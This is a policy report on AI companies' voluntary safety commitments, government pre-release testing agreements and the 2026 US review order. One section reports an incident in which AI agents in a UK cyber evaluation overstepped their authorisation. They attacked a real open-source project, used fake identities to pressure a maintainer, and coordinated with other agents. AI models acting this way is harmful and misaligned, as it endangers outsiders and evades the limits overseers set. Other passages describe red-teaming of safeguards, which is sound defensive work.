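The 16 companies scored about 53% on average. The top six were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier AI safety. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten. Forum members also have the most money and the most advanced models, and some of the commitments made little sense for the other companies, so the whole difference shouldn't be credited to the association. Scale AI, for instance, promised to protect model weights although its main business isn't training models. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69% and the September group 45%. The researchers suspect this is because the first group's ordinary business was closer to what the commitments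 described.

Scores varied even more from promise to promise. The promise to mark AI-generated audio and images had the highest average, 92%, partly because companies that made no audio or image generators got full marks by default. The eight that did make them still averaged 84%. The promise to reward outsiders who report flaws averaged 34%, and eight companies scored zero on it.

Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven scored zero: Adobe, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, Palantir, Scale AI, Salesforce and Stability AI. The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, which doesn't match the companies' individual scores. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, each meeting two of the three indicators. Only Anthropic disclosed a programme for detecting insider threats.

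Companies' results on information sharing depend on whether the measure is joining a forum or sharing information. All sixteen had joined a forum, because all of them belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. For only seven of them, the researchers found a forum that shared information about risks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, because they had signed testing agreements with the institute.

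The study's main limitation is that it measures only what companies disclose. A company that protects its model weights well but doesn't say how gets the same zero as one that leaves them unprotected. Six of the eight commitments, including the one on model weights, included no promise to publish anything, and companies have good security reasons not to describe their defences. The 17% therefore means that the public has little evidence of good security, not that security was bad. Still, each indicator was met by at least one company, which suggests that the others could have disclosed more.

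Some scores are probably too generous because the researchers gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company also did something that undermined it. For example, Meta worked with two child-safety organisations, so it got the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

Companies rated themselves even more generously. Meta counted publishing information about its models as "information sharing", and Salesforce took credit for a bug-bounty programme without specifying that it covered AI systems. The researchers rejected both claims. They also summarise an earlier check by *MIT Technology Review*, which asked the first seven signatories directly and found a similar overall picture. The six that replied had made progress on red-teaming and watermarking, but less on sharing information and reporting to the public.

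### The Bletchley statement on testing

The British government sought access to models for months before it hosted the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had announced that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI would give British researchers early access, according to Morrison's *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week*. At the summit, ten countries, the EU and the leaders of AI companies issued a statement on testing.

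The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) contains the statement in full. In it, the companies and governments "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests of next-generation models. Developers "have responsibility" to devise and carry out safety tests, and governments "plan, depending on their circumstances", to invest in their own ability to test. The statement does not commit any company to giving a government any model by any date.

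British officials described a stronger agreement. The UK government announced in a press release that countries and companies had agreed a "ground-breaking plan" that involved testing models before and after deployment. A later official account published by the UK Parliament described "commitments from companies in attendance" to allow testing before deployment.

Within months, Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not given the new UK institute access to their models before release, and that only Google DeepMind had. The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, relayed this in its newsletter as a sign that the commitments had fallen through. The three companies broke a promise only if the official account is right, because the published statement did not commit them to giving this access. But under the official account, the terms were private and perhaps never precise. Either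 way, the government had publicly claimed more than it could show in writing, so it had little to hold the companies to.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced in Seoul on 21 May 2024, went further than the first two sets. Sixteen companies signed at first, including firms from China, South Korea, France and the United Arab Emirates. Four more joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

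AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the companies' commitments. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in France in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless the company reduced them, and explain what the company would do if a model reached one. "In the extreme", the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below their thresholds.

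That is the strongest promise in any of the three texts, because it could require a company to give up a product. But each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government only "as appropriate", and judges for itself whether a model has crossed one. Companies must be open about all this except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit", and each company decides when those exceptions apply. Companies must also explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing risks. Their approaches "may evolve" as long as they publish the reasons.

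Some signatories had little to change. The commitments drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy. Their text also repeats the eight White House commitments almost word for word, as "current best practices". The main change for those three companies was that they had now made these promises to two governments, while most of the other signatories had to develop a framework for the first time.

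### Who met the deadline

In March 2025, a month after the deadline, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed published frameworks from twelve of the twenty signatories. Ten were among the original sixteen signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. The other two, Magic and Nvidia, had joined later.

Six signatories had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework dealt with AI that runs on its devices. xAI had published a draft, and the version the Future of Life Institute later cited dates from August 2025, six months after the deadline.

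The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that campaigns for stricter corporate behaviour, found that ten of the original sixteen firms had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. The ten included Meta and xAI, even though both had published frameworks. The group gave six companies an F, and the highest grade was a B-minus, for Anthropic.

The deadline still seems to have made a difference. At least twelve companies had published or announced frameworks by late 2025, more than half of them that year, according to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). There is no obvious reason why so many frameworks would have appeared around the promised date if companies had written them only when it suited them. The pressure seems to have gone once the date passed. In November 2025, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) still counted eight of the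 twenty signatories without a framework, including all three Chinese companies.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria and found the commitments so vague that it was difficult to predict what a company would decide or to determine afterwards whether it had kept them.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

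Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and advertised it as leading common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". It published no model card, which describes how a developer built and tested a model. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, compare this omission with three promises: the White House commitments, a G7 code of conduct from October 2023, and the Seoul commitments. Google told them on 2 April that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming".

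The next day, a Google executive told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental" and that a model card would follow when the product was ready for its full launch. TIME reported that Google had, days earlier, made the model available to all of its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions.

Google published a short model card 22 days after the release. On 28 April it published a 17-page version with results from specific tests, including "significant" though not yet dangerous improvements in areas such as hacking. The longer version mentioned outside testers without naming them. In an open letter published in August by the activist group PauseAI, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of a "failure to honour" its Seoul commitments.

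Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments. It told TIME that it had shared the model with the UK AI Security Institute and outside experts, including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But the institute received the model only after its public release.

The case against Google is weaker on timing than the letter suggests. Neither the White House text nor the Seoul text sets a deadline for a report, and Google did eventually publish one. The texts also don't clearly require a government to test a model before release. But the "experimental" label is a poor excuse, because the White House promise covered significant "public releases", and a model that anyone can use for free is surely one. Google's position was also weak when it declined for months to name its testers, since it had promised in Seoul to explain how outsiders were involved.

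The letter in effect asked Google to add details missing from the original promises. Nolan (2025) reports in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* that the signatories wanted Google to define deployment as the moment the public can use a model, publish safety reports on a set timeline, and name every outside tester and give the test dates.

OpenAI's safety report for its Deep Research tool was also late, by 22 days, and by late August xAI had not published one for Grok 4, which it released in July. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was "not a frontier model" because other OpenAI models did better on many benchmarks. The argument is self-serving, but it fits the texts of both sets of commitments reasonably well. They define the models they cover by comparison with the best available, so a company can release a powerful new model outside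 their scope if it already has a stronger one.

### Where the promises stood in 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies, seven of which had signed the Seoul commitments, and uses evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic and Meta had published frameworks and implemented most of the measures in them. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI had published theirs but were still implementing them. Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) had no published framework almost sixteen months after the deadline. The claims about implementation rest largely on the companies' own statements, which the institute could not verify.

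The index also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped their strongest promise, to pause on their own if their models approached specified danger levels, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) cautions that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. That is a good reason to be careful with the index's grades, which ran from C-plus for Anthropic to F for three companies. It matters less for the finding about pledges, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a company's framework.

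The Seoul text lets approaches "evolve", so a company could argue that such a change is allowed. But the text contains no exception for what competitors are doing, and a limit does little to constrain a company that can move it when close to reaching it.

Information sharing had progressed since the White House study. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced an agreement under which members including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would share information about threats, flaws and worrying capabilities. In February 2026 it said members had done so but did not specify which companies or what kinds of incident were involved. Sharing with governments was less consistent. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of a serious incident.

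### Which wording companies kept

Companies were best at keeping promises that required one easy, visible action. All sixteen White House signatories joined a forum and published their models' capabilities, which also advertised their products. All except Apple published the uses they considered inappropriate. Most of the Seoul signatories published a framework, which took more work, but they had promised a specific document by a specific date.

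Some promises used verbs so vague that a company could hardly break them. It is difficult to show that anyone failed to "work toward" sharing information or to "invest in" security. The researchers had to invent their own test for the White House commitment to "empower" trust and safety teams before they could score anyone on it, and only Google and Inflection passed.

Precise wording alone was not enough. The insider-threat programme is among the most specific items in the White House text, yet only one company in sixteen gave public evidence of having one. Outsiders could not tell whether a company had kept that promise, and the company lost nothing by staying silent. In the Gemini dispute, everyone could see that the report was missing, but the promise had no deadline, and Google released the report only after the model was in use.

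Firms' record is weakest on promises that could delay a product or give outsiders some control over it. Only two of the sixteen White House signatories showed that they shared non-public information with the government. The Bletchley text did not require firms to give British testers access before release. Four leading developers have since loosened their pledges to stop at a dangerous threshold. None of these promises carried a penalty, and keeping them could have meant releasing a product later than a competitor.

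## What do government testing agreements contain, and what have they changed?

The public pledges did not settle how governments would get access to models for testing. American and British officials negotiated access with each company separately, and their agreements have given them much deeper access than the Bletchley statement promised. They have used it to find weaknesses in safeguards, which the companies then fixed. There is far less evidence that a finding has ever delayed a release.

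### The American agreements

On 29 August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI and another with Anthropic. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes them as not legally binding. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would have access to each company's major new models before and after public release. The institute and the companies would also study how to measure and reduce risks, and the institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

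NIST presented the memoranda as building on President Biden's executive order on AI. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but the testing continued, which suggests that the companies had their own reasons for it.

The institute's purpose changed more than its testing did. In 2024 NIST described its job as advancing the science of AI safety and addressing the risks of advanced systems. When Commerce Secretary Lutnick renamed it CAISI in June 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce added the tasks of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other countries and ensuring US dominance of international AI standards. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's mission is now to focus its security evaluations on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical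 weapons, and to assess rival countries' systems and look for back doors in them. The later renaming to CAISSI, which followed an order dated 29 September 2026 according to Compton (2026) in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, seems to change only the vocabulary.

A focus on demonstrable risks is practical because a tester can check, for example, whether a model writes a working exploit. But it may leave less room for dangers that nobody has yet demonstrated, such as a model that deceives its operators. Those dangers were somewhat speculative in June 2025 and became much less so in the summer of 2026.

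CAISI announced three more agreements on 5 May 2026, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, officials also disclosed that they had renegotiated the earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. They did not say which clauses had changed or which side wanted the changes. The announcement gives more detail than the 2024 one about how testing works. Developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, evaluators from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

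### The British arrangements

UK AISI began with a weaker formal position. According to its list of publications, it reported in February 2024 that it had started testing advanced systems before deployment. Politico later reported that most leading developers had not given it early access. The two reports are compatible because the institute had not said whose systems it was testing.

The dispute had eased by the end of the year. AISI lists two joint pre-release evaluations with the American institute, of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (November 2024) and OpenAI's o1 (December 2024). The American memoranda, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August, probably helped. The two institutes had agreed in April to test models jointly and share access to them, so a company that had accepted American testing gave up little more by letting AISI take part.

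Later British memoranda combined safety research with other business. The government's February 2025 memorandum with Anthropic covered the use of AI in public services, and its July 2025 memorandum with OpenAI covered investment in data centres as well as work with UK AISI. The institute signed a new research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025. In May 2026 it announced a partnership with Microsoft on testing dangerous capabilities and safeguards, the same day CAISI announced its own agreement with the company.

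These wider deals give Britain more to offer a developer in return for access, but also more to lose from a dispute. A minister who hopes a company will build data centres in the north of England has some reason not to press it over a late safety test, though nobody has shown that this has happened.

UK AISI tests for a broader set of dangers than its American counterpart's mission emphasises. AISI said that in its first year it built tests for cyberattacks, chemical and biological misuse, the abilities of autonomous agents, the strength of safeguards, and effects on society. In October 2024, it said it chooses models that it expects to match or beat the best available at general tasks. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, first published in December 2025, combines results from two years of tests. The UK government says it will use the report to inform policy and guide its work with developers.

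### One test from access to result

OpenAI's work with both institutes in the summer of 2025 is one of the best-documented examples of how a test proceeds. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two projects. CAISI looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer and visits websites for a user. UK AISI attacked the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping someone make a biological weapon.

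The British work started in May and continued past the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. CAISI used its early access to ChatGPT Agent to learn how the system worked, then attacked the released version. Much of the useful work therefore took place while the public was already using the product, although officials usually describe these agreements as providing for tests before release.

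OpenAI gave UK AISI access that the public would not get, including versions of the models without some of their refusals, prototypes of new safeguards, and the company's internal guidance on biological misuse. The testers could also read the reasoning that OpenAI's monitoring models generate before either flagging a conversation or letting it pass. OpenAI turned off its system for banning suspicious accounts, which would otherwise have repeatedly banned the testers.

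Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company provided similar help, supplying model versions that ranged from completely unprotected to fully protected. Testers could develop an attack on an unprotected version and then refine it against each added layer of defence. They also saw the scores Anthropic's filters gave each attempt, so they could tell whether they were getting closer to a successful attack.

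Where the models ran is harder to establish. OpenAI built special configurations for UK AISI, while the 2026 American agreements allow tests in classified environments. NIST has not said whether developers give it a copy of the model for these tests or connect officials to their own machines. A copy on government computers is another copy that could be stolen, but if the model stays with the developer, the developer may be able to see the government's questions.

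The institutes have their own tests. To test cyber skills, UK AISI uses 95 narrow tasks at four difficulty levels and simulations of multi-step attacks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. It also limits how much computing power a model may use on a task. The institute found in 2026 that raising this limit changes how capable a model appears, much as allowing ten hours instead of one did in the first section's example.

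Developers still have some influence over what a test measures. In the biological work, UK AISI devised the attacks, but OpenAI's policies defined misuse, so an answer they allowed would not have counted as a failure even if a government biologist objected to it.

OpenAI received the findings quickly. Its staff met with UK AISI about once a week, and they worked in rounds in which the institute attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute attacked it again. Anthropic kept daily channels open with the testers during critical periods. In the US, officials from other agencies can also see results, and they regularly give feedback through an interagency group called the TRAINS Taskforce.

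OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of this work on 12 September 2025, and UK AISI published its own within a day. The timing suggests coordination, but none of the parties has explained who may publish what, or whether a developer can remove a finding from a government report.

No public term requires a company to act on a finding. NIST refers to "voluntary product improvements". British AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that the institute is not seeking to mandate requirements for developers. The agreements therefore supply only the test, which is the first part of an operative standard. Any release threshold, and any duty to respond when a model crosses it, comes from the company's own safety framework or from elsewhere, such as the separate review under Executive Order 14409.

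| Question | What is public | What is not public |
|---|---|---|
| When does access begin? | Before release, continuing afterwards | The minimum number of days, and whether a company must wait for the results |
| Which version do officials test? | Often one with safeguards reduced or removed | Whether a company may refuse to supply it |
| Where does the model run? | Classified environments are possible in the US | Who holds the copy, and what the developer can see |
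| Who chooses the tests? | The institutes use tests of their own | Whether a company can rule out a subject or method |
| Who sees the findings? | The developer and, in the US, other agencies | What limits apply to their use outside testing |
| Who may publish? | Governments and companies have both done so | Whether either side has a veto |
| Must the company act? | Improvements are voluntary | Whether it must reply to a serious finding |

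The first row is probably the most important unknown. An institute that gets a model three days before release can do little more than run its standard tests, and CAISI's experience with ChatGPT Agent shows how much extra time can matter.

### What the findings changed

CAISI found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent. Its experts at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. After more analysis, they found a way to combine the flaws with a weakness specific to AI systems, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

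UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports about its biological safeguards. Different reports led OpenAI to change the product, change how it enforced its rules, or give its filters new training. OpenAI reports that the institute considered the whole system substantially stronger by the end. A general method of evading the safeguards still existed, but developing one had become difficult and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned the person trying.

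Both governments tested several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a filter meant to catch attempts to get round a model's safeguards. They tested it on models including Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 before release and continued afterwards. Anthropic fixed several weaknesses individually, but one attack exposed a more general problem that led the company to redesign the structure of its safeguards. This is the most substantial change that either company describes. When Anthropic published its account, it was still working on a newer attack that the testers had found with an automated system.

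The governments' accounts agree with the companies' but add little independent evidence. NIST credited CAISI's evaluations with "concrete security improvements" and referred readers to the companies' posts for details. In *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, AISI likewise welcomed what the two companies had shared. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* also relied on what OpenAI and Anthropic had said. All these accounts trace back to the same few people. The basic facts are probably right, since otherwise officials would have endorsed repairs that never happened, but nobody outside the arrangement has checked whether the repairs lasted.

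The companies might have found some of the flaws without help. OpenAI had tested its biological safeguards for more than 5,000 hours across three campaigns, with other outside partners involved. UK AISI still found problems, partly because it had information and privileges that ordinary attackers lack. OpenAI notes that malicious users would have had much more trouble discovering some of these failures, so the repairs are real, but each one did not necessarily prevent an attack.

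A company would also want to make these repairs for its own sake. A flaw that lets a stranger take over a customer's accounts is bad for business, and OpenAI needed only a day to remove it. The 2025 cases are good evidence that government testers find things developers miss. But neither company reported that a government finding had postponed a release, so the cases are weak evidence about whether an agreement can get a company to accept something it would rather avoid, such as a month's delay.

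Nuclear weapons provide a clearer case of a government supplying knowledge that a developer lacked. Much of the information that makes a question about weapon design dangerous is secret, so a private company can't easily write a reliable test for such questions. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the US Energy Department responsible for the country's nuclear warheads, began assessing Anthropic's models in 2024. It later gave the company a list of warning signs, at a level of secrecy that Anthropic's engineers could work with. Anthropic could not have replaced this list by spending more on testing. It used the list to build a filter that separates worrying conversations from ordinary ones about subjects such as nuclear power and medicine. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that the filter had been 96% accurate in early tests. This is the company's own figure, and an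 accuracy rate alone doesn't show how many dangerous conversations the filter missed.

Testing has also produced guidance for companies that have no agreement with either government. UK AISI drew on three years of evaluations for its October 2026 proposals on technical best practice. NIST has published practices for responding to incidents during training and evaluation. It is also taking comments until February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring uplift.

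All these examples come from a small and unrepresentative part of the testing. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but every AI model named in NIST's list of the centre's output since its renaming is Chinese, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Anyone can download those models, so CAISI needed no agreement to test them and had no developer's secrets to protect. CAISI has published least about the models it can access only by agreement.

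UK AISI has become more open. When Raconteur profiled it, the institute had published detailed evaluations of only two models, although it had tested 22 under conditions of anonymity and found ways round the safeguards of every one. It has since published findings about named models from Anthropic and OpenAI, including Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. But neither institute has published enough for readers to tell how many serious flaws officials reported, what share the companies fixed, or whether a company ever ignored one.

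The agreements could be more or less effective than the published findings suggest. Companies have more reason to publicise a flaw they fixed in a day than one they decided not to fix, which would make the agreements look better than they are. But a finding serious enough to change a release might well be classified, in which case the public record would omit the agreements' most important successes.

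### Harm to people outside the agreement

On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. They discovered that AI agents in a routine cyber evaluation had been acting against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions in its *Incident Report*, published in August.

The institute had been comparing two simulated computer networks by asking seven models to break into them, over 122 runs. Two of the models took unauthorised actions, in ten runs altogether, and their results differed greatly.

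| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It used several invented identities to press a maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. The agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same task, and later agents found and used what it had left behind. Most of the 19 actions came from this line of activity, so they are not independent evidence of how often such behaviour occurs.

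UK AISI found no real-world harm from the activity. It acknowledged that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases because people were careful, not because a technical barrier prevented it. The activity had begun on 25 July, three days before anyone noticed. Staff stopped every run within about an hour of the alarm.

The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, to match what a human attacker would have, so they had not broken out of a sealed system. It had also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. These conditions make a test of maximum ability informative, and the agreements exist partly to make them possible. The institute also made mistakes. In some runs it had set up the task wrongly, so that going beyond the intended limits appeared to the agent to be the only way to succeed. It had not told the agents to avoid deceiving outsiders, and it had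 no system for monitoring the test as it ran. These mistakes do not explain all the misbehavior, because it also occurred in some runs where the agents had correct instructions.

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that a second independent tester disclosed incidents on the same day. Anthropic and OpenAI had already disclosed incidents from their own work. The British case is therefore hard to blame on one laboratory's carelessness or to use as a reason to leave testing to developers.

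It does show a gap in how governments and developers arrange these tests. The two parties to a testing agreement can each protect themselves by negotiating terms on secrecy, access and use. The volunteer who maintained the software project was not a party and had not been asked to accept any risk, and no public term of any agreement would have provided for compensation if the attack had worked.

AISI reports in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that the incident led it to pause its highest-risk cyber evaluations, tighten control of internet access, add live monitoring and change how it designs tests. It resumed most of its work around the beginning of October, about two months after the incident.

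Developers kept releasing models in the meantime. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reported the staged release of GPT-6 Astra on 4 September. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes the agency's safer testing of Astra before the release. Other language models simulated the outside world, so that nothing Astra did could reach a real person. With its cyber filters off, Astra attempted unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 had.

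OpenAI, by contrast, reported that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time in a test where Astra never did, according to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket. Both results may be correct because the tests were different, which is a good reason to have more than one tester. Socket also noted that OpenAI described independent findings of simulated attacks in its technical report on Astra but left them out of the launch announcement. UK AISI published its own account on 28 September, more than three weeks after Astra's release.

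## How were the terms of the 2026 US pre-release review negotiated?

CAISI's testing agreements don't publicly specify how long officials get with a model before its release. In the spring of 2026 the White House began working on a review with a fixed period, negotiating mostly with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Under industry pressure, the administration shortened the period it had first proposed. The government kept control over which models the review would cover and kept the finished terms secret.

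### From Mythos Preview to a draft order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it was limiting the release of its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because the model could find and exploit security flaws in software. This caused alarm in Silicon Valley and Washington, according to NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

The administration had previously shown little interest in AI safety measures. By the end of April, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had met once with technology and security companies and once with trade groups to discuss frontier models. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported that the office was discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of AI used by federal, state and local governments. The plan would have set conditions for government users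 without restricting sales to anyone else.

A broader plan was developing at the same time. According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), officials briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and some officials wanted the government to see new models first without being able to block them. Others seemed to want more. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) recounts that some of them publicly compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that must approve medicines before companies can sell them.

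The draft that reached the president in May was closer to the modest version. It ruled out licensing and let developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days. The Information reported that cloud providers, chip companies, cybersecurity firms and banks also attended a briefing on it.

The White House invited AI executives to a signing ceremony on 21 May, then cancelled it hours beforehand. Lennett attributes the cancellation to an overnight campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, who reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted". Trump said publicly that he did not want a "blocker" to America's lead over China. Musk's and Zuckerberg's companies were not among the three at the first reported briefing, so the administration may have settled its draft with some developers before winning the support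 of others.

### What changed before the signing

Trump signed the order in private on 2 June. Some accounts mistakenly give the date of the cancelled ceremony, 21 May, and Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, incorrectly gives 3 June.

The main change was a cut in the government's early access from up to 90 days to up to 30. According to BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, some industry officials had wanted 14. The government therefore made a large concession, giving up 60 of the 76 days between its first proposal and the lowest figure reported from industry. However, 14 days may have been an opening bid that nobody expected the government to accept.

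The concession is also narrower than it looks, because under the text in the Federal Register the 30 days come before a developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", not before public release. The order sets no limit on how long those partners may have the model before the public does. If officials take 30 days and the partners then have another 30, ordinary customers wait 60. News reports often omit this stage, including one by O'Brien of the Associated Press, which describes a review of up to a month before public release.

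The order also doesn't set out what happens if officials are still testing on day 30. A developer could not sue under the order to enforce the limit or the promise of "appropriate" protection for its secrets, because the final section creates no rights enforceable against the government. A developer that wants binding protection for its secrets therefore has to get it in a separate agreement.

BGR identifies one other notable change. The May draft listed the director of NIST among the officials whom the agencies designing the review must consult, while the signed order lists the Secretary of Commerce, acting through that director. The difference is small because NIST is part of the Commerce Department, but it gave Secretary Lutnick a formal place in the process shortly before he became one of the main officials dealing with developers over their releases.

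### What industry did not win

The industry shortened the review but gained no control over what triggers it. The NSA director still sets the classified threshold, and the government shares its assessments with developers only "as appropriate". Ropes & Gray points out that a developer may not know in advance whether its model is covered, and that the criteria will not go through the public comment period usual for federal standards.

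Participating developers also have to share the choice of trusted partners with the government. Without the framework, a company decides for itself which customers get an early version of its product. Under the order, it "collaborates" with the government on that choice, but the order does not specify who has the final say if they disagree.

Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the signed order a "minor win" for the technology industry. He thought Sacks had perhaps "won the battle of delaying the executive order, but he lost the war", since practically the same document was signed anyway. His view of the text seems right. The delay changed how long the government's access could last, but the government still controlled the test and the threshold that determine whether a model faces the review.

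Developers kept one protection that they had won in the May draft. Nothing in the order's section on frontier models may be read to "authorize the creation of a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" at any stage from a model's development to its distribution.

But the clause limits only what officials can do under that section, so it is not a general promise that the government won't stop a release. A later section expressly preserves the powers that agencies have under other laws. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, against Anthropic.

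### The talks of July

The order gave officials 60 days to design the framework "with AI developers", which left much to negotiate, including the terms for protecting companies' secrets.

By the beginning of July, the two sides were discussing benchmarks, timelines, and who would get access to new models in the United States and abroad. Stan (2026), in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*, cites a Financial Times report that an announcement could come within a week, but it took another month.

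The cyber office sent a draft to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the three companies submitted joint edits, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider. The office sent the draft around the middle of July, according to 杨's *特朗普政府即将敲定AI自愿监管框架*, a Chinese summary of an article in The Information that relied on three unnamed people. Nobody has published the draft or the edits, so outsiders cannot tell what the companies asked for or got.

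The companies responded jointly, although their public positions differed. 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes those positions. OpenAI wanted Congress to set one national standard in place of differing state laws. Anthropic favoured mandatory testing and even a government power to block dangerous releases. Google proposed an independent, industry-backed body under federal supervision to check voluntary safety audits.

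A joint set of edits would presumably contain only what all three companies could accept. If Manzini's "toughest firm principle" applied here, the edits would have been close to the most reluctant company's position, and Anthropic's support for a blocking power would have had little effect on them. This is speculation, but it is a reason not to treat a company's public position as evidence of what it asked for in private.

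Google's idea resembled one that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was working on. According to 杨, Bessent's proposal would have created an independent AI regulator modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private body that oversees American stockbrokers. The AI industry would have paid for the new regulator, which would have answered to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The proposal followed public complaints from Anthropic and OpenAI about the government's involvement in their releases.

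The companies also had no single counterpart in the government. By early August, the White House had still not put one official in charge, according to 高, and Bessent, Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross were leading the work together. That makes bargaining harder, because a company that satisfies one of them can't be sure it has satisfied the others.

At the end of July, outsiders still did not know how the review would work, what counted as a frontier model or whether taking part was really voluntary (Hess, 2026, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*).

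### The meeting of 4 August

On 3 August a White House official said the framework had been ready by its 1 August deadline. The three companies had commented on a draft, but the official said the administration was talking to "many more" firms, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Company staff went to the White House the next day to go over the text.

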